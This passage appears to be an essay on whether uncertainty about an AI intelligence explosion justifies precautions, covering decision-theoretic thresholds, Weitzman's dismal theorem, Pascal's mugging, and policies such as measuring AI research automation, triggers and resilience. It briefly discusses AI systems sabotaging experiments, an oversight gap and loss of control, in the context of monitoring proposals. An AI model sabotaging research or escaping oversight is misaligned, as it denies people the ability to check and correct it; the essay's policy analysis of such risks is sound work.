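The selection argument implies that more searching should produce better discoveries. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, so outsiders could ask companies to report whether their best new methods are getting better. A hundredfold increase in independent experiments with no increase in the size of the largest improvements would be evidence against unknown accelerators. A small increase in their size would be harder to interpret, because the best of 1,000 ideas is only moderately better than the best of 100.

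Companies could also record when each bottleneck appears and how long it lasts. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks. If each bottleneck, starting with code review, holds up progress for less time than the one before, Lambert and Allen should expect less friction. Increasingly long delays would be evidence for the complexity brake, particularly if companies were using much more AI labour to overcome them.

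Under Davidson's formula, the manufacturing estimate of −0.4 allows only a sixfold speed-up while computing power stays nearly constant. That estimate could not be right for AI research if algorithms improved ten times as fast as before under those conditions. If progress levelled off at two or three times the old rate as AI labour kept growing, Davidson's range would look too optimistic. Anthropic's present speed-up does not show which estimate is right, because its computing power has been growing too.

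Lambert proposes watching how companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. He argues that companies would make research a far higher priority if more of it reliably produced much faster progress. A falling share for research would therefore support his view, and a rising one would weaken it. This evidence is indirect because companies also need revenue and may misjudge the value of research.

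Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to speed up narrow, checkable work such as making models more efficient, and they doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They would have to reconsider if AI systems that were still bad at open-ended research quickly produced several generations of models, each better than the last at a wide range of work.

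## Whether ignorance is a reason for caution

Step 5 of the objection is that there is little reason to act now on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Low confidence in an explosion is not enough to establish this, as the comparison with house insurance showed.

### The probability at which a precaution pays

On the reckoning used earlier, a precaution is worthwhile when *p* × *f* × *L* (the probability of an explosion, the share of the loss prevented and the loss itself) exceeds its cost, *C*. Dividing both sides by *f* × *L* gives

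*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth taking. The table gives this threshold for three precautions against a loss of 10,000 units, using invented costs and shares.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report how far they have automated research | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Governments prepare the means to stop large training runs | 20 | 5% | 4% |
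| Everyone halts AI research for a year | 600 | 20% | 30% |

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an explosion at 50%, and Thorstad's arguments persuade her to lower it to 10%. She should stop supporting the halt, but she has no reason to change her mind about the other two. Rejecting the reports as well would require a probability below 1%, which is hard to defend given the chance that her argument is flawed.

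Her lower confidence does change how the reports compare with other uses of the money. At 50% confidence, they prevent an expected loss worth 50 times their cost, but at 10% only 10 times. If she can afford only one project and another returns 20 times its cost, she should now choose that one. A critic could defend step 5 this way, but he would have to identify the better project.

### When wider uncertainty matters in itself

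People may be unsure both whether AI would change the world and how fast. Suppose one forecaster is certain that technology will soon advance three times as fast as now. Another thinks there is an even chance of no change and of a fivefold speed-up, so her average forecast is also three times the current speed. If harm grows in proportion to the increase over the current speed, both expect the same harm. If harm grows with the square of that increase, the second forecaster expects twice as much, because (0² + 4²)/2 is 8 and 2² is 4.

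Harm might well grow more than in proportion to the pace of change, because people can adapt to moderate increases in pace but not to extreme ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

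But wider uncertainty can also lower the expected harm. Once a society has lost everything, further acceleration can't add to its loss, so harm eventually levels off. The benefits of faster progress may also grow more than proportionally with its speed. Anyone who argues from uncertainty to caution therefore needs to explain how both harms and benefits change as progress speeds up.

If a harm would be irreversible, people have another reason to take a precaution they can drop later, because learning more wouldn't let them undo the harm. However, precautions can have permanent effects too. A company that pauses its research can start again, but it may never regain its lead over a less careful rival.

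### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme losses can outweigh everything else in a decision. It also listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of possible disasters on a scale similar to climate change.

Suppose future consumption is *c* times today's, and let *y* = ln *c*, so a collapse makes *y* a large negative number. If we knew exactly how widely *y* varied, we might use a normal distribution, under which extreme falls are too rare to matter. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data, and averaging over the spreads consistent with those data turns the normal distribution into a Student-*t* distribution, which has fatter tails. A fall ten times the usual size has a probability of about one in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but about one in 3,600 under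 a Student-*t* distribution with four degrees of freedom.

An extra unit of consumption is also worth more to people who have almost nothing. In the standard model its value is *c*^(−η), or e^(−η*y*), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If *g*(*y*) is the Student-*t* distribution, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is proportional to

∫ e^(−η*y*) *g*(*y*) d*y*.

As *y* falls, *g*(*y*) shrinks only like a power of *y*, while e^(−η*y*) grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite, and no finite amount of data can change that. This result is Weitzman's **dismal theorem**. Taken literally, it implies that carrying even a tiny amount of consumption into the future with certainty has infinite value.

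Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. For individuals, estimates of the value of a life are around 100 times a person's consumption. Weitzman calculates that if civilisation is worth 1,000 times consumption and η is 2, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of its end. Nobody knows which multiple to use, and the same formula gives 33% for a multiple of 100 and 98% for a multiple of 10,000.

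He called the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether it would stop all progress if people took it too literally. He also asked how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of possible remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. He said he did not know the full answers.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He also showed that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption *c* near zero is proportional to *c*^*k*, and the expected loss is finite whenever *k* + 2 is greater than η, the coefficient of relative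 risk aversion.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect what anyone does, however terrible they would be. In the threshold formula, *f* is zero for those asteroids. An argument for caution about AI likewise has to show that the precaution would help in the extreme cases cited to justify it.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found that some of the criticisms apply only to Weitzman's original set-up. He extended the theorem to cover policy choices and showed that it can still hold when no policy is certain to protect the future. But he accepted the objection to the utility function. Replacing that function removes the infinity, but people must then decide how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole. Millner showed that this is harder than asking individuals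 how bad it would be for them. Even if each person's possible loss of utility has a limit, society's total loss may not, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

Weitzman's more modest point still holds despite these criticisms. People learn little about extreme outcomes from ordinary experience, and they understand some dangers much better than others. Collision records and known orbits suggest about a one in 500,000 chance that an asteroid of the largest kind he considers will hit Earth within two centuries. He worried less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. An intelligence explosion has no comparable record or natural trial, so it is closer to the kind of danger that concerned him, although he thought climate change was the most serious on his list.

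### Precautions have risks too

Governments and campaigners often express caution about poorly understood dangers as a **precautionary principle**. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Most people can accept this, and it is enough to reject step 5 if the critic's only reason for inaction is uncertainty. But it does not specify which measures are cost-effective.

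The Wingspread Statement of 1998 gives a strong version of the precautionary principle. It says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established the causes, and that those who want to carry out the activity bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this would require companies to show that automating AI research is safe before they do it.

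The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids every option, including the precautions. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects some patients from side effects while others die waiting for treatment. Halting AI research would delay any medicines it might have helped discover. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give present-day examples of harm from caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They say that people resist self-driving cars although the cars are safer than human drivers, and that some places ban AI legal advice.

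Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that people can avoid this paralysis by applying one standard to both the danger and the precaution against it. They first decide how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence of it they need, to justify a precaution. For example, they might restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. A precaution is acceptable only if the same rule does not forbid it. If several precautions pass, people should prefer the least costly.

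A reporting rule easily passes that standard because nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. A worldwide halt that governments enforced by threatening military strikes might not pass, since it could start a war. A voluntary pause by one company is harder to judge. Steel's method depends on the standard people choose, and if "serious harm" includes a few years' delay to important medicines, the method will rule out many more precautions.

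### Pascal's mugging

The threshold formula has a weakness, because a large enough *L* can justify almost any precaution. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in 2007 and called it **Pascal's mugging**. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the man will pay, the man can promise a reward worth ten trillion wallets. Handing over the wallet then has an expected return of ten wallets.

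The stranger can always name a bigger number, and Pascal has no evidence that would let him lower the probability at the same rate. Someone who claims that an intelligence explosion would decide the fate of 10⁵⁰ future people can argue in much the same way, because with so many lives at stake, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

A small probability is better grounded if people can explain where it came from without mentioning the stakes. The asteroid estimate passes this test because it would be the same if the Earth were uninhabited, but would change if astronomers found more asteroids or corrected their calculations of the orbits. Pascal's probability has no such source. Another stranger could promise him the same reward for keeping his wallet, and he would have no reason to believe one man more than the other.

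Estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion differ in how well they meet this standard. One based on returns to research or on METR's measurements at Anthropic can change when new data arrive. An estimate for an undiscovered trick that produces superintelligence overnight is much closer to the stranger's promise, unless its defender can describe a mechanism, as Byrnes tries to do. An argument based on a 5% or 10% chance is not a Pascal's mugging, and Yudkowsky has complained that people see enormous stakes and wrongly assume that the probability must be tiny.

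Even when an event is fairly likely, one person's action can have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. A small donation might have a one-in-a-billion chance, and the donor may have no better evidence for that figure than Pascal has for his. One practical check is to count only harm to people alive today. If a precaution is still worth taking, the case for it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers.

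### Cluelessness and unawareness

Some philosophers deny that ignorance is a reason for or against caution. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness. Her example of the simple kind is helping someone across a road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but refusing to help could equally lead to a tyrant's birth, so the two possibilities cancel out and need not affect the decision. In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them.

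MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two ways to slow an intelligence explosion. One is mandatory safety tests, which could reduce its peak speed. The other is to speed up algorithmic progress now. Fewer improvements would then remain for AI to find when it takes over research, so the software loop would run short of computing power sooner. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the first would slow AI companies down today and the second would speed them up.

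Anthony DiGiovanni extended this line of thought in a 2025 series of essays on **unawareness**, which means not having thought of some of an action's possible consequences. An impartial altruist, who gives equal weight to everyone the action affects at any time, would need to weigh all of its possible consequences. DiGiovanni argues that she cannot justify a precise expected value for them, and that any range she could justify is likely to include both positive and negative values. If so, impartial altruism gives her no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

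In the threshold formula, this makes even the sign of *f* uncertain. Suppose *p* is 20%, *L* is 10,000 and a policy costs 10. If *f* could be anywhere from −2% to 5%, the policy's net value lies between −50 and 90. Giving every value of *f* in that range equal weight produces an average *f* of 1.5% and a net gain of 20. DiGiovanni would object that equal weights are arbitrary and that an effect nobody has thought of could lie outside the range.

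His argument is hard to answer if the aim is to improve the whole future. It is less of a problem for a government that wants to protect its citizens over the next twenty years, because fewer unforeseen effects have time to build up. It also does not help the critic with step 5, since doing nothing about AI has unforeseen consequences too. A policy that mainly gathers information is less exposed to the problem than one that tries to change the speed of progress, although publishing the information could still encourage a race.

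### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Several policies do not require anyone to describe the missing discovery. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues, including Greaves (2026), propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. They say automation might speed up defences against misuse more than it speeds up new dangers, or the reverse, and they want data that could show which is happening.

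Some of the measures use figures companies already have, such as the number of human researchers, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and the actions AI systems may take without human approval. Others would need new work, such as tracking how researchers spend their time or counting attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments. No single measure is reliable, since a company might, for example, lay off researchers because it is short of money. But if AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work, the reason to worry is clearer.

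Chan and colleagues define the **oversight gap** as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The gap could shrink if AI helps people check work, or grow if AI produces more than people can understand. Some of the relevant data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

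Observers could detect almost any kind of breakthrough by tracking how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same test score. A sudden large drop would show that somebody had found something important, even if the company kept the method secret. However, this would give little warning of the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, because he thinks early versions would score too badly to attract attention.

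Current measurements are not always good enough to support a decision. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that said the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It said that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully.

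### Triggers and the missing fire alarm

Measurements are more useful if people have already agreed how to respond to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances might never persuade everyone that something serious was happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a **trigger point** that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers.

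Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explains why such an agreement might matter. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that it is socially acceptable to leave, even though the smoke may already have been better evidence of a fire.

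He expects no equivalent for advanced AI, because people will be able to explain away each new achievement. At a conference, he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They hesitated, and their eventual answers were much more tentative than their earlier statements that general AI was decades away.

A trigger agreed in advance could do part of a fire alarm's job, because people would no longer have to decide whether it was embarrassing to react. But they would also have to agree on how to measure whether the trigger had been reached. Anthropic's figure of 26% for Claude's share of its model research, for example, includes work done under human supervision. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger could choose a stricter definition, which would give a lower number.

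The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose the danger begins when AI does 80% of the research, AI's share doubles every six months, and governments need two years to respond. The share would double four times in those two years, from 5% to 80%, so the trigger has to be set at 5%. A trigger that low might go off many years before any danger, or when there is none. A trigger of 50% would leave only about four months. If a new paradigm made AI far more capable almost at once, there might be no useful warning.

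Yudkowsky is therefore right that nobody should wait for an unmistakable sign, but triggers still suit the incremental and steady-flow versions of the self-improvement argument, in which AI's share of the work rises over months or years. Precautions for a sudden new paradigm have to be in place beforehand.

### Keeping the option to slow down

Governments can prepare to slow AI development without slowing it now. They could learn where the largest computing clusters are, write the necessary laws and work out how to check that rivals had slowed down too. Economists say this flexibility has **option value** because it lets people wait for better information before they fully commit.

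Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units, and a halt would cost 10 units and prevent half of the loss. Halting now would prevent an expected loss of 5 units, which is less than the halt would cost. Now suppose that preparing for a halt costs 1 unit, and that warning signs appear in 60% of the cases where disaster is coming and in 5% of the others. If a government prepares and halts only when it sees warning signs, it prevents an expected loss of 3 units, and halts cost it an average of 1.05. Including the cost of preparing, it is 0.95 units better off on average than if it never prepared or halted.

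If the signs appear in only 30% of the dangerous cases, preparing produces a net loss of 0.25. The option is worth keeping only if the warnings are good enough, which makes better measurement more valuable. This calculation also assumes that governments would use the option, but a president who expects a rival country to continue may ignore the warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a comfortable lead would find it easier to slow down, particularly if it could credibly promise to share the benefits with the countries behind it.

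### Resilience

People can also reduce the harm from a breakthrough without predicting it or slowing it down. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI system with abilities nobody expected.

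*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle of adaptation that societies can repeat as AI changes, and treats resilience as the ability to carry out that cycle. Most existing policies are meant to control which capabilities developers build and release. Adaptation means accepting that some dangerous capabilities will spread and looking for ways to avoid, resist or repair the damage.

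Slow adoption of AI can provide some protection too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures are one reason safety-critical fields can take decades to adopt new methods. But this caution may be weakening. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

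Resilience is easier to defend against Sunstein's objection than a halt is, because back-up systems and better security have benefits even if AI progress stalls. It also depends less on knowing whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* proposes resilience as an alternative to measures such as restricting what companies can release, but notes that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

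The main limitation of resilience is that it may help least in the worst cases. Spare generators and secure software could contain many kinds of damage, but they might not stop a system far more capable than the people who designed the defences. If most of *L* comes from permanent loss of control, resilience could prevent a large share of ordinary disasters but reduce the total expected loss only slightly.

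### Which problems can wait

If AI is going to become much better at solving problems, it may make sense to leave some problems until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for drug discovery, where later AI may make much of today's manual searching irrelevant. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, since both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

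Other problems may arise before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power and then control the more advanced systems that might otherwise have restored the balance. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and new institutions take years to negotiate no matter how good the advice is.

Because neither the United States nor China knows which of them will develop superintelligence first, they could agree that the winner will share the benefits. Suppose one of them thinks it has a 20% chance of winning everything, and it values a share of the benefits at the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45 to it, while the gamble is worth only 0.20. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. In this case, ignorance is a reason to act soon, because the agreement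 becomes harder to reach as people learn more.

### What companies and governments had promised by late 2026

Most of the commitments in force or announced by December 2026 involve disclosure, testing and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises are voluntary.

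According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. If AI's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double at least three times before those audits begin.

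Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI. That aim could cover many different projects, so the amount is weak evidence of how well the money will protect anyone.

Commitments to slow down are much weaker. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses alone bears most of the burden and prevents little of the loss if its rivals continue, so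 its threshold for pausing is much higher than the threshold for a pause that everyone joins.
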